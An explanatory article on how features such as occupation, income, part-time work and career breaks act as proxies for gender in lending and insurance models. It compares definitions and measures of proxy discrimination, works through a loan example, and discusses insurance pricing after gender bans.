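# Proxies for gender: how income, occupation and other features carry gender into decisions, and how far the two can be separated

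## How gender comes to be tied to income, occupation and other variables

A proxy for gender is, roughly, a recorded fact about a person, such as occupation or income, that can stand in for gender in a decision that doesn't use gender directly. Gender is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend. Lenders, insurers and employers often leave it out of their decisions, some because the law requires it and some because they think it fairer. But women and men differ on average in their jobs, earnings, working hours and how often they leave work for a time, so a decision that depends on any of these can still come out differently for women and men. A lender has a good reason to look at income, because it bears on whether a borrower can repay, but income also gives some information about the borrower's gender.

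Suppose a bank's loan form has no box for gender, only boxes for occupation, income, weekly hours and years of unbroken employment. Occupation can give away the most. The official US count for 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, includes these shares:

| Occupation (US, 2025) | Women, % of workers |
|---|---|
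| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 82.4 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2 |
| Accountants and auditors | 59.1 |
| Credit counselors and loan officers | 50.1 |
| Lawyers | 42.9 |
| Surgeons | 25.9 |
| Software developers | 20.3 |
| Mechanical engineers | 11.2 |
| Computer network architects | 8.0 |

Network architects are 92% men, so that job title strongly predicts an applicant's gender, but knowing that an applicant is a loan officer doesn't help predict it.

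Income is a weaker clue to gender because the earnings of women and men overlap heavily. Women who worked full-time in the US had median earnings of $1,089 a week in 2025, 82.1% of the men's $1,326, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026). These figures average eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey. Half of the men earned less than $1,326, and many women earned more.

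Weekly hours are linked to gender because women are more likely to work part-time. In the UK, 36% of employed women and 14% of employed men do so, according to Working Families' *Key stats for Reference* (2026). In a workforce with equal numbers of women and men, women would therefore make up 72% of part-timers and 43% of full-timers. The box for unbroken employment reflects time away from paid work. Among British people aged 25 to 49 who neither work nor look for work, looking after home or family is the reason for 54.1% of the women and 11.9% of the men.

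### Where the correlations come from

*International Equal Pay Day* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), attributes the pay gap to unequal care responsibilities, occupational segregation (the concentration of women and men in different jobs) and unequal access to well-paid work. These causes are hard to separate. For example, someone who needs short or predictable hours to look after a child has fewer occupations to choose from, and those jobs may pay less.

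British figures illustrate how occupational segregation leads to differences in income. Ciphr, a payroll software company, analysed 2026 pay data from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Women hold 73% of full-time jobs as care workers, where the median salary is £28,738. They hold 17% of full-time jobs in programming and software development, where the median is £59,863, and 39% of jobs as financial managers and directors, where the median is £80,000.

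Men's and women's pay also differs within occupations. Ciphr puts the hourly pay gap at 0.3% for care workers, 13.7% for programmers and 23% for financial managers. Men earn more in 78% of the 279 British occupations with reliable figures, and women earn more in 20%; among full-time barristers and judges, women earn 24.3% more. In the US, the Institute for Women's Policy Research, or IWPR (2026), found that women earned less than men in all 20 of the occupations that employ the most men. Broad job titles explain some of these gaps, since "financial manager" covers both a branch accountant and a finance director. Whatever the cause, two applicants who list the same occupation may still differ in income, which gives a lender a further clue to their gender.

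Part-time work widens the overall gender pay gap in the UK. In April 2025 the median hourly pay of full-time women was 6.9% below that of full-time men, while the median for part-time women was 2.9% above that of part-time men. Across all employees, the median for women was 12.8% lower, a wider gap than in either group. The House of Commons Library, in a briefing quoted by the Church Times, explains that part-time jobs pay less per hour and that far more women than men hold them. By April 2026, according to Ciphr's reading of the ONS data, the full-time gap was 6.8% and the gap for all employees was 12.3%. The ONS reports that the full-time gap shrank by more than a quarter over the decade to 2025. These estimates depend on how the survey weights different employers. Euronews (2025) reported on researchers who argued that the official figures do not properly weight jobs in small, young private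 firms, and who re-estimated the gap with a revised weighting. The ONS replied that new methods would make only a small difference.

Career breaks may help explain why the gender pay gap is wider among older workers. US women aged 16 to 24 earned 90.1% of what men of that age earned in 2025, while women aged 25 and over earned 81.9%. In the UK, the full-time gap at ages 40 to 49 was 9.1% in April 2025. A research director quoted in Incomes Data Research's *Gender pay gap is largest for women over 40* (2025) attributed this to the lasting effect of motherhood on pay. Age comparisons alone cannot establish that, because women in their forties also belong to an earlier generation than women in their twenties, with different schooling and first jobs. Changes in women's earnings after a birth are better evidence. A House of Commons Library briefing, which the podcast The Bench Report summarised,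 describes a sharp fall in women's earnings after the first child, which economists call the child penalty.

Past lending practices tied credit history to gender. Until the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, US lenders could lawfully refuse a married woman credit in her own name, or discount her wages on the assumption that she would soon stop working. A couple's borrowing often went on the husband's record alone. The direct effect must be fading as those borrowers age, but a model that rewards a long credit history still rewards something that older men had more chance to build than older women did.

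All of these figures treat gender as having two values. The list of releases in ONS's *Employee earnings in the UK* (2026) shows that the ONS publishes a "gender pay gap" from tables that break pay down "by sex", with no third category. Research data are much the same. Adult, a set of US census records that computer scientists have used for decades to test fairness methods, has only male and female; 31% of its men and 11% of its women earn over $50,000. Statutes mostly use the word "sex". Evidence about people who fit neither category is therefore thin, and "gender" below means the two-valued entry in the data unless a source draws a finer distinction.

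### A worked example

Suppose a bank has the files of 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and sorts their occupations into well-paid and low-paid.

| | Men | Men approved | Women | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid occupation | 60 | 48 (80%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Low-paid occupation | 40 | 20 (50%) | 70 | 28 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 100 | 46 (46%) |

The bank approved 68% of the men and 46% of the women, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap was 20 points in well-paid occupations and 10 in low-paid ones, so, as with British pay, the overall gap is wider than the gap within either group. This is because a larger share of women than men worked in low-paid occupations, where the bank turned down both sexes more often. There is more than one defensible answer to how many of the 22 points should be attributed to occupation.

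The table also does not show why approval rates differed within an occupation. Loan officers may have held women to a higher standard. Or they may have applied the same standard to everyone, but the women in well-paid occupations may have earned less than the men there or had shorter employment records.

### The basic tools

In the bank's files, occupation is a *feature*, a recorded variable that a model can take as input. A *model* is a procedure that turns features into a prediction or a decision. A computer now usually fits the model to past cases, called the training data, by finding which features went along with which outcomes. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that had more applicants than it could handle in the 1980s. The school built a program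 to sort them, using admission decisions from earlier years as training data. The earlier selectors had favoured men and people without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences.

A *conditional average* is the average of something among people who share a given feature, such as the 40% approval rate among women in low-paid occupations. The share of women in each occupation group is also a conditional average. Half of the bank's applicants are women, but women are 70 of the 110 people in low-paid occupations (64%) and 30 of the 90 in well-paid ones (33%). Because these shares differ from 50%, an applicant's occupation gives some information about their gender.

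A *regression coefficient* is the difference in predicted outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one feature when the other features in the equation stay the same. If the equation for approval contains gender alone, the coefficient for being a woman is −22 points, simply the overall gap. With occupation added, the equation becomes

approval rate = 52.8 − 14.4 × (woman) + 25.3 × (well-paid occupation)

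and the coefficient for being a woman shrinks to −14.4. This is an average of the two gaps inside the occupations, with a weight of 0.44 on the 20-point gap and 0.56 on the 10-point gap. The weights come from the fitting procedure (ordinary least squares), which counts a group for more when it is large and has women and men in more equal numbers. Nothing in the calculation makes −14.4 the effect of discrimination. It is a summary of the table, and another feature in the equation would change it again.

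Researchers represent effects with a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. For the bank, one arrow might run from gender to occupation, another from occupation to approval, and a third directly from gender to approval. Occupation is then a *mediator*, because gender affects it and it affects approval.

A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. Rich parents can help a child into a well-paid career and can also help repay the child's loan, so occupation and repayment would be somewhat correlated even if salary had no effect on repayment. Few things cause a person's gender, so confounding is mostly a problem when estimating the effect of occupation on the outcome.

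A *collider* is a variable affected by two others, and holding it fixed can distort the relationship between them. Suppose the women and men who apply for loans have the same distribution of savings, but the bank requires more savings from women. Approval is then a collider, because it depends on both gender and savings. Approved women will have more savings on average than approved men, even though the applicants didn't differ. Banks often have repayment records only for approved borrowers, and someone who studied only that group could wrongly conclude that women are more careful with money.

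The last tool is *calibration*, which measures how closely a model's predicted rates match what happens: if a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the borrowers it gives a 10% risk of default will default. A model can be well calibrated overall but not within each group. If equal numbers of women and men receive that 10% score, and 8% of the women and 12% of the men default, the total is still 10%, but the model overstates the women's risk and they pay too much for their loans. Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) reports that the pricing model of a large US online lender rated women as riskier than their repayments justified. The report found the same pattern in two criminal justice risk-assessment tools, where women had lower rearrest rates than men with the same score.

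### How redundant encoding entered computer science and law

Deleting the gender column from a model's data, an approach that computer scientists came to call fairness through unawareness, may not remove the model's bias. *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, by Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, explained why in 2008 by studying the if-then rules that software extracts from past decisions. A rule to refuse credit to people from a certain district can discriminate against a protected group without mentioning it, if outside knowledge such as a census links the district to the group. In 2012, *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, listed "redundant encoding" among the ways to discriminate while appearing blind. This means that other features also contain the information in a protected attribute, so deleting the attribute does not delete the information.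 The paper proposed deciding openly which people are alike for the purpose at hand and treating them alike. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, brought the idea of proxies into legal scholarship in 2016. It argued that proxies are one of five ways a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because the features that best predict a good employee or borrower may also best predict group membership.

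By 2025, the failure of unawareness was textbook material, but how much harm proxies do compared with other faults in the data was still an open question. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) damaged the training data from seven standard datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data did less harm than the literature had assumed. Proxies combined with label bias, meaning recorded outcomes that are biased against a group, could do far more harm. If the loan officers in the worked example did hold women to a higher standard, the bank's files have both problems, because the approvals are biased against women and a model can partly infer gender from occupation.

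## What makes a feature a proxy for gender

In the bank's files, women are 64% of the people in low-paid occupations and 33% of those in well-paid ones. Whether this makes occupation a proxy for gender depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed several conflicting ones. The loosest counts any feature that correlates with gender as a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the definitions and finds this one very broad, because almost any two interesting variables correlate at least weakly. Correlation also varies with the population. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a feature has no correlation with the protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the US, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It is unclear which correlation should count for hiring software sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta.

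### Capacity and use

Tschantz distinguishes a feature's *proxy capacity*, the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from it, from its *proxy use*, the extent to which it affects the model's output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of faces. A computer can probably infer skin colour from them, but a face-recognition system doesn't necessarily use that capacity in a way that disadvantages anyone.

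A model may not use a feature that could carry gender, either because the feature doesn't help predict the outcome or because other features predict it better and the training procedure may penalise complicated models. Someone with access to the model can check whether it uses a feature by changing only that feature in one applicant's file and running the model again. If the bank's model turns down a receptionist but would have approved the same person as a technician, it uses occupation.

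### Why the feature predicts the outcome

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, add a condition about why a feature is useful. They define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. They imagine a life insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because that risk is why it predicts claims. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most members are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that already included race.

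In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) gives the example of a car insurer that predicts claims from whether a customer shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there presumably has no bearing on how someone drives, but it helps to identify men.

An auditor can test for this by adding gender to the model and seeing whether the feature becomes less useful. In the bank's files, the approval rate was 73.3% in well-paid occupations and 43.6% in low-paid ones, a difference of 29.7 points. The equation from the first section also includes gender, and its coefficient for a well-paid occupation is 25.3 points. So about 15% of occupation's apparent usefulness came from its link with gender, because the bank approved women less often than men in the same occupation. If it had approved both sexes at the same rate within each occupation, adding gender would have left the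 coefficient unchanged. Biased past decisions can turn an ordinary feature into a partial proxy in this sense.

Comparing coefficients can go wrong when two features carry the same information. Tschantz points out that some regression methods then split the weight equally between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, considers a stricter version of the definition, from the US Federal Reserve, in which the feature predicts the outcome only through its link with the group. A practical objection to such a definition is that the same feature can be a proxy when a lender predicts one outcome and not when it predicts another, and nobody can test it without outcome data.

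### Association together with influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) wanted a definition of a proxy that software could check. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, they define it as an intermediate step in a model that both tracks the protected attribute and affects the output. They illustrate this with simple home loan rules in a city with two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. A bank that lends only in the mostly white zip codes uses a proxy for race. A bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code does not, because its rule is unrelated to race, even though zip code still reveals race.

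A third bank disguises its use of race. In white areas it lends to people who are very interested in a loan, and in Black areas it lends to people who are not and would probably turn the loan down. Loan approvals are uncorrelated with race, so an auditor who compared approval rates would find nothing. Datta and colleagues still count this as proxy use, because the rule begins by sorting people by race. They also proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties they consider reasonable, because a proxy's effect can cancel out later in the model's computation. Auditors therefore need to see the model's code to apply their definition.

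They require the association to run both ways. Tschantz explains this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for women and men. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but sex doesn't reveal the locker number. The choice of locker room and the user's sex each reveal the other, so only the locker room is a proxy. Datta and colleagues measure the association between an intermediate step X and a protected attribute Z as

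d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X when Z is known. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. *Influence* is the probability that the decision changes when one person's value of X is replaced with that of another person picked at random. A model has proxy use if some step in it exceeds chosen thresholds for both, and a human judge then decides whether that use is acceptable.

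*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) adapted the idea to models that add up weighted features. A component is any sum that takes some fraction, from none to all, of each term in the model. Its association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. A user can exempt one feature whose use is justified, as a lender might exempt income. The exemption doesn't cover a component that combines the exempt feature with others and tracks the protected attribute much more closely than the exempt feature does alone.

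Suppose the bank approves everyone in a well-paid occupation and nobody else. Two people picked at random fall into different occupation groups 49.5% of the time, so occupation's influence is large by the 2017 measure. By the 2018 measure its influence is 1, meaning that it accounts for all of the model's variance. Its association with gender is 0.035 by the 2017 formula and 0.091 by the 2018 one. Yeom and colleagues, who use the 2018 formula, advise against thresholds much higher than 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, occupation would be a proxy by the 2018 formula but not by the 2017 one.

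### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases. Some entries are judgements, because published work hasn't analysed all of these cases.

| Case | Correlates with gender | Proxy capacity | Two-way association plus influence | Useful because of its link with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation in lending | Yes | Moderate, high for some jobs | Depends on the threshold | In part |
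| Pregnancy in hiring | Weakly | Complete for the few who are pregnant | No | Not if the employer wants to avoid absences |
| Length of credit history | Probably weakly | Probably low | Probably not | Probably little |
| Height for a physical job | Strongly | High | Yes | Depends on what the job needs |
| Correlated feature that the model ignores | Yes | Any level | No | No |

Pregnancy is the most awkward case. Suppose 2,000 people apply for jobs, half of them women, and 20 of the women are pregnant. The correlation between pregnancy and gender is only 0.10, and someone who guessed gender from pregnancy alone would be right 51% of the time. Gender doesn't predict pregnancy well either, because 98% of these women aren't pregnant, so the two-way measure is about 0.01. If the employer wants to avoid paying for leave, pregnancy also fails to fit Prince and Schwarcz's definition, read literally,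 because it predicts leave among women too and so would stay useful in a model that included gender. Yet courts treat pregnancy as a clear case. As Weerts and colleagues recount, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. A definition that misses pregnancy is a poor guide to rare features that clearly indicate gender.

Height can be like the genetic test for sickle cell anaemia that Tschantz uses as an example. The result correlates with race, but it predicts the disease through biology, so it seems odd to call it a proxy for race however strong the correlation is. If a warehouse job involves reaching a high shelf, height matters in the same direct way, whatever the applicant's gender. But if the employer really wants strength and prefers tall applicants because men are stronger on average, height is at least partly a proxy for gender.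 The measures of association and influence would be identical in both cases, because neither takes account of what the job requires, which Datta and colleagues leave to a human judge.

A feature can do harm without being much of a proxy for gender, and length of credit history is an example. Sharma mentions it as a possible proxy for age. Its link with gender is probably strongest among people who were adults before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. But a long record of repayment is presumably informative about both women and men, so most of its usefulness doesn't come from gender. A model that rewards it may still disadvantage older women.

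A feature's capacity to predict gender can't establish discrimination on its own, because a decision may ignore that feature. What counts as ignoring a feature is somewhat debatable, since causal definitions by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues also include the effects a feature has through other features.

Tschantz lists further considerations, such as whether the model also receives the protected attribute, whether outcomes differ between the groups and whether the proxy causes that difference. He thinks the term fits better when more of these conditions hold, and when they hold more strongly, and he doesn't choose a single definition. He also doubts that researchers should try to eliminate proxy discrimination as such, because a definition would have to be artificially narrow to avoid ruling out almost all classification.

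### Measuring how much a feature reveals

The simplest measure of capacity is correlation. In the bank's files, the correlation between occupation and gender is 0.30. Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so if women were concentrated in the middle of the income range and men at both ends, income could predict gender well and still have a correlation of zero with it.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it also detects relationships that aren't straight lines. In the bank's files, occupation removes 6.7% of the uncertainty about gender. For Adult, the old census dataset, Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information of 0.099 for occupation and 0.271 for "relationship", a person's relation to the head of the household. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the counts they print imply that the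 maximum for sex in this dataset is about 0.64. On that basis, occupation removes about 16% of the uncertainty and relationship about 43%.

The 43% figure is an average, and for some people gender can be predicted almost perfectly from relationship. Of the 19,716 people listed as husbands, all but one are men, and of the 2,331 listed as wives, all but three are women. Other categories are mixed and lower the average, such as "not in family", which has 5,870 women and 6,713 men.

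A third approach is to train a second model to predict gender from the features. In the bank's files, the best prediction is "man" for anyone in a well-paid occupation and "woman" for anyone else, which is correct for 60 men and 70 women, or 65% of the 200 people. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for this prediction as for the decisions, so that it can detect the same kinds of pattern. A simple model might miss a combination of features that a complex lending model could use.

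The percentage of correct guesses is misleading when one group is larger. Two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so a guesser that always answered "man" would be right 67% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that the guesser gives a randomly chosen woman a higher chance of being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the bank's two occupation groups, the AUC is 0.65. This equals the share of correct guesses because there are equal numbers of women and men.

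These measures are averages over everyone in the data, so they can miss a small group whose gender is obvious. Weerts and colleagues note that searching many subgroups for such cases is also risky, because some will appear to reveal gender just by chance.

### Several weak features together

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one group over another. In the bank's files, 70% of the women and 40% of the men work in low-paid occupations, so the likelihood ratio for a low-paid occupation is 70/40, or 1.75. The odds that an applicant is a woman start at 1 to 1. Learning that the applicant works in a low-paid occupation raises them to 1.75 to 1, a probability of 64%.

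Suppose the files contain two more features with the same likelihood ratio, perhaps part-time work and a career break, and all three point towards a woman. If the features are independent of each other among women and among men, their likelihood ratios multiply:

1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75 = 5.36

The odds are now 5.36 to 1, and the probability has risen from 50% to 84%. In practice the probability would be lower, because part-time jobs are often low-paid and so the features would overlap.

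The 84% also applies only to applicants who have all three features. If each feature occurs among 70% of women and 40% of men, that is about 34 of the 100 women and 6 of the 100 men. For the rest, the features either conflict or all point towards a man. Guessing the gender that most of the three features point to would be right about 72% of the time overall, compared with 65% for occupation alone.

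Features can also reveal gender in combination, even when each reveals little alone. Weerts and colleagues distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are combinations. In their example, a boys' school starts admitting girls. After some time, the school's name and a graduate's age may each reveal little about gender, but a graduate old enough to have left before girls were admitted must be a man.

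Yeom and colleagues found complex proxies for race in a model that predicted violent crime in US communities from 90 features. The best single feature had an association of 0.73 with racial composition, while a combination of 58 features had an association of 0.85. They found much weaker proxies in their approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Every component with an association above about 0.04 with race or gender had an influence of 0.05 or less on the model's output, and the proxies for gender were weaker than those for race.

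### Sharma's test for small revealing groups

Sharma's November 2026 paper proposes a test that looks for the most revealing part of a feature instead of averaging over all of it. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The user first chooses a group, such as women, and finds its share of the whole population, π. The user then divides the feature into regions. For occupation, each job can be a region, and for income, the regions might be ten bands with equal numbers of people. Next, the user calculates the share of women in each region. If the largest share reaches a threshold T, the test flags the feature as a proxy. Small regions give unreliable shares, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

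The threshold comes from the same arithmetic as the likelihood ratios above. The user decides how many times a region must multiply the odds of belonging to the group, and this number is B. The threshold is then

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. Sharma adjusts the threshold this way because a fixed one would treat groups unequally. To reach 95%, a region would have to multiply the odds by 614 for the 3% group, but by only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of the population.

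The bank's two occupation groups pass the test easily. Being in the low-paid group multiplies the odds that an applicant is a woman by 1.75, and being in the well-paid group doubles the odds that the applicant is a man. More detailed job titles could fail. If half the applicants were women and the jobs had the US shares from the first section, preschool teachers (97.1% women) would exceed the 95% threshold, but network architects (92% men) would not.

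Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 artificial records, in which the protected group was 20% of the population and T was 82.6%. The table shows average results for three features about twice as revealing as the threshold required.

| Artificial feature | Largest local rate | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group share rises steadily with the feature | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
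| Group concentrated in one band | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Rare yes/no value, 1% of records | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The largest local rate exceeded the threshold for all three features, while AUC and correlation barely detected the concentrated band. The design somewhat favoured the test because the band coincided with one of the ten regions, and Sharma notes that a band split across two regions would look weaker in both. When the features were exactly as revealing as the threshold required, the average rates were 0.74 to 0.81, so the test would often have missed them.

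In Adult, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. The only occupation it flagged was private household service, which has 242 people, 94% of them women. Its mutual information with sex is 0.004 and its AUC is 0.50, so either measure would have missed it.

Sharma's other real dataset, Californian records from the American Community Survey (ACS), gave a result about race, not gender. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately likely to belong to the census category "some other race", and the test flagged education as a proxy. Sharma set B to 3 for this example. If B had been 19, as it was for Adult, the threshold would have been about 72% instead of 28%, and the test would not have flagged education. The result therefore depends heavily on B, and Sharma lets the organisation running the test choose it.

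The test also depends on knowing who belongs to the group. Lenders often have to estimate this, and errors make revealing regions look less revealing than they are. In Sharma's example, the group makes up 95% of the people in a region but appears to make up 86%, so the threshold has to be lower.

Sharma acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that the test examines one feature at a time. Six independent features, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.75, would pass easily, but together they could multiply the odds by 29. Sharma also proposes a way for lenders to adjust flagged features instead of deleting them, but it doesn't remove complex proxies either.

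### What reconstructing gender shows about harm

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to guess gender from the records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. They had already trained other models to predict default from the same data, in twelve set-ups that combined two types of model, three ways of correcting for the small number of defaults, and data with or without personal details such as age and marital status.

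The best model for guessing gender had an AUC of 0.65. Age was the most useful feature, followed by marital status. Models given only financial data did worse, though the study gives no separate AUC for them. Credit limit and the most recent bill were among the most useful features in those models.

However, the default models treated women and men almost equally by the usual measures. The ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions was close to 1, and the differences in those rates and in the models' error rates were close to 0. Navya and colleagues conclude that such measures miss a bias, because the data still contain gender.

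The evidence for that conclusion is weak. An AUC of 0.65 is the same as the bank's two occupation groups achieve on their own, so the Taiwanese data give only a modest clue to any one customer's gender. The guessers were also trained to predict gender, and the patterns they learned may not have helped a model trained to predict default, as with the bank that lends in one white and one Black zip code.

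Navya and colleagues also found that age and marital status contributed differently to predictions for women and for men. But a model that isn't given gender treats a woman and a man with identical records the same way. A difference in age or marital status between the women and men in the data is enough to make the average contributions differ.

The reassuring measures are not conclusive either. Datta and colleagues' third bank would also have passed them. If women in the data defaulted less often than men, equal predictions would overstate women's risk. The default models were also only 76% to 78% accurate. About a quarter of the customers defaulted, so predicting that nobody would default would have been about 75% accurate. A model that did little more than this would show hardly any gap between the sexes.

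How accurately gender can be guessed from a set of features limits the gap in approval rates that decisions based only on those features can produce. If nobody could guess better than chance, women and men would be approved at the same rate, apart from random variation. In the bank's files, the best guesser is right 65% of the time, and a rule based on occupation alone can produce a gap of at most 30 points. It does so by approving only the well-paid applicants, who make up 60% of men and 30% of women. The limit is the same for an AUC of 0.65, provided that no better guesser exists. The Taiwanese data could therefore have allowed a substantial gap, but the default models produced almost none. To find out whether those models harmed women, an auditor would need to compare predicted with actual defaults for each sex and check whether changing a customer's marital status changed the prediction.

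## What happens when gender is left out of the data

Suppose the bank replaces its loan officers with a model trained to imitate their past approvals, and gives the model occupation but not gender. Two applicants in the same occupation get the same score, whatever their gender. The model can still pass on some of the officers' preference for men, because it will give occupation more weight than the officers did.

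### How occupation absorbs gender's coefficient

The gender-aware equation from the first section has the form

approval rate = a + b × (well-paid occupation) + c × (woman)

On a scale from 0 to 1, b is 0.253 and c is −0.144. A second equation predicts gender from occupation:

woman = g + d × (well-paid occupation)

Here d is the share of women in well-paid occupations minus their share in low-paid ones, or 0.333 − 0.636 = −0.303. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

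approval rate = (a + c × g) + (b + c × d) × (well-paid occupation)

This is the equation that a model without a gender column will fit. The result is exact for ordinary least squares, because the part of gender that occupation doesn't predict is uncorrelated with occupation and so can't affect its coefficient. Statisticians call the extra term, c × d, omitted-variable bias. For the bank, the new coefficient is

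0.253 + (−0.144) × (−0.303) = 0.253 + 0.044 = 0.297

The officers approved women less often than men in the same occupation, and fewer women had well-paid occupations. The blind model therefore attributes some of the advantage of being a man to having a well-paid job.

The model scores everyone in a well-paid occupation at 73.3% and everyone else at 43.6%. The average score is 61.5% for men and 52.5% for women, a gap of 8.9 points before rounding, compared with 22 points in the officers' decisions. Because 60% of the men and only 30% of the women have well-paid occupations, the gap would be 7.6 points even if occupation had kept its original coefficient of 0.253. The other 1.3 points come from the effect of gender that the occupation coefficient absorbed.

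Leaving gender out adds so little to occupation's coefficient because occupation predicts gender only modestly in these files. It would have added nothing if the officers had treated women and men in the same occupation alike, or if occupation were unrelated to gender. If they had favoured women by 14.4 points instead, the coefficient would have shrunk to 0.210, and the blind model would have understated how much occupation mattered to them. With several features, each coefficient shifts by c times that feature's slope when all the features are used together to predict gender. Hours and career breaks could therefore absorb parts of gender's coefficient that occupation does not.

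Complex models don't have a single coefficient for occupation, but Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, use a formula that covers them too. If m(x, woman) and m(x, man) are a gender-aware model's predictions for a woman and a man with features x, the blind prediction is

m(x) = m(x, woman) × P(woman | x) + m(x, man) × P(man | x)

The weights are the shares of women and men among people with those features. In well-paid occupations this gives 0.60 × 1/3 + 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.733, as before. If the features identified gender perfectly, one weight would be 1 and the other 0, and the blind model would reproduce the officers' full 22-point gap.

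### Car insurance after gender bans

Young men have more accidents than young women, and more severe ones, so car insurers used to charge them more. California banned the use of gender in car insurance from January 2019. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines how insurers responded. Demirci used the pricing rules that US insurers must file with state regulators to compare the weight of each factor before and after the ban, and a national travel survey to identify which characteristics, such as the model of car, predicted a driver's gender.

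California's ban on using gender to price car insurance reduced the price gap between young men and young women but did not close it. Demirci compared young drivers with older drivers in California and found that a gap of 15% had shrunk by 8 percentage points. When the comparison was with young drivers in other states, the estimated reduction was 4 points. Insurers also raised the risk scores of car types associated with young men by up to 20%. Drivers of some models paid up to 10% more, regardless of their own gender and driving record.

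This is what the omitted-variable result predicts. A young woman who drove a car popular with young men lost the discount for being a woman and also paid more because of the car. The price gaps come from a survey of household spending, so they may partly reflect how much cover people bought. The changes in risk scores are more direct evidence because they come from the insurers' own filings.

European insurers have not been allowed to charge women and men differently since December 2012, following a court ruling discussed in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business* (Lima Rego, 2014). Yet British car insurance quotes still differ by the applicant's title. According to the consumer organisation Which?, 30-year-olds who chose "Mr" were quoted over £1,100 on average in early 2025, more than those who chose other titles. Two price-comparison sites told Which? that title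 doesn't directly affect the price. The averages don't compare people with the same car, mileage and driving record, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from proxies.

Whether occupation is a proxy for gender is disputed in British motor insurance. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that Fitch Ratings, a credit-rating agency, considers occupation a valid risk factor in its own right. Fitch cites a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, mostly men, got lower quotes than state-enrolled nurses, mostly women. Mobile disco owners got the highest quotes, presumably because they drive late at night.

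The survey supports the claim that occupation predicts risk, but it can't rule out that insurers now use occupation as a proxy for gender. In 2011 insurers could still use gender directly, so there was little of gender's effect left for occupation to pick up. Comparing premiums for the same occupations before and after the ban would be better evidence. If occupation has become a proxy, premiums for young plumbers, for example, should have risen relative to those for young nurses, even among drivers who are otherwise alike.

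### Tests that put the protected attribute back

An auditor can look for absorption with the previous section's test, comparing a feature's coefficient with and without the protected attribute in the equation. But it is hard to tell whether a shift in the coefficient could be due to chance.

Huang and Hooker (2026) argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that auditors often calculate this wrongly when they test an insurer's prices. The usual formulas assume that prices contain random variation, but a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same price. The usual test also treats the two equations as independent, even though they describe the same prices, which makes the shift look more uncertain than it is.

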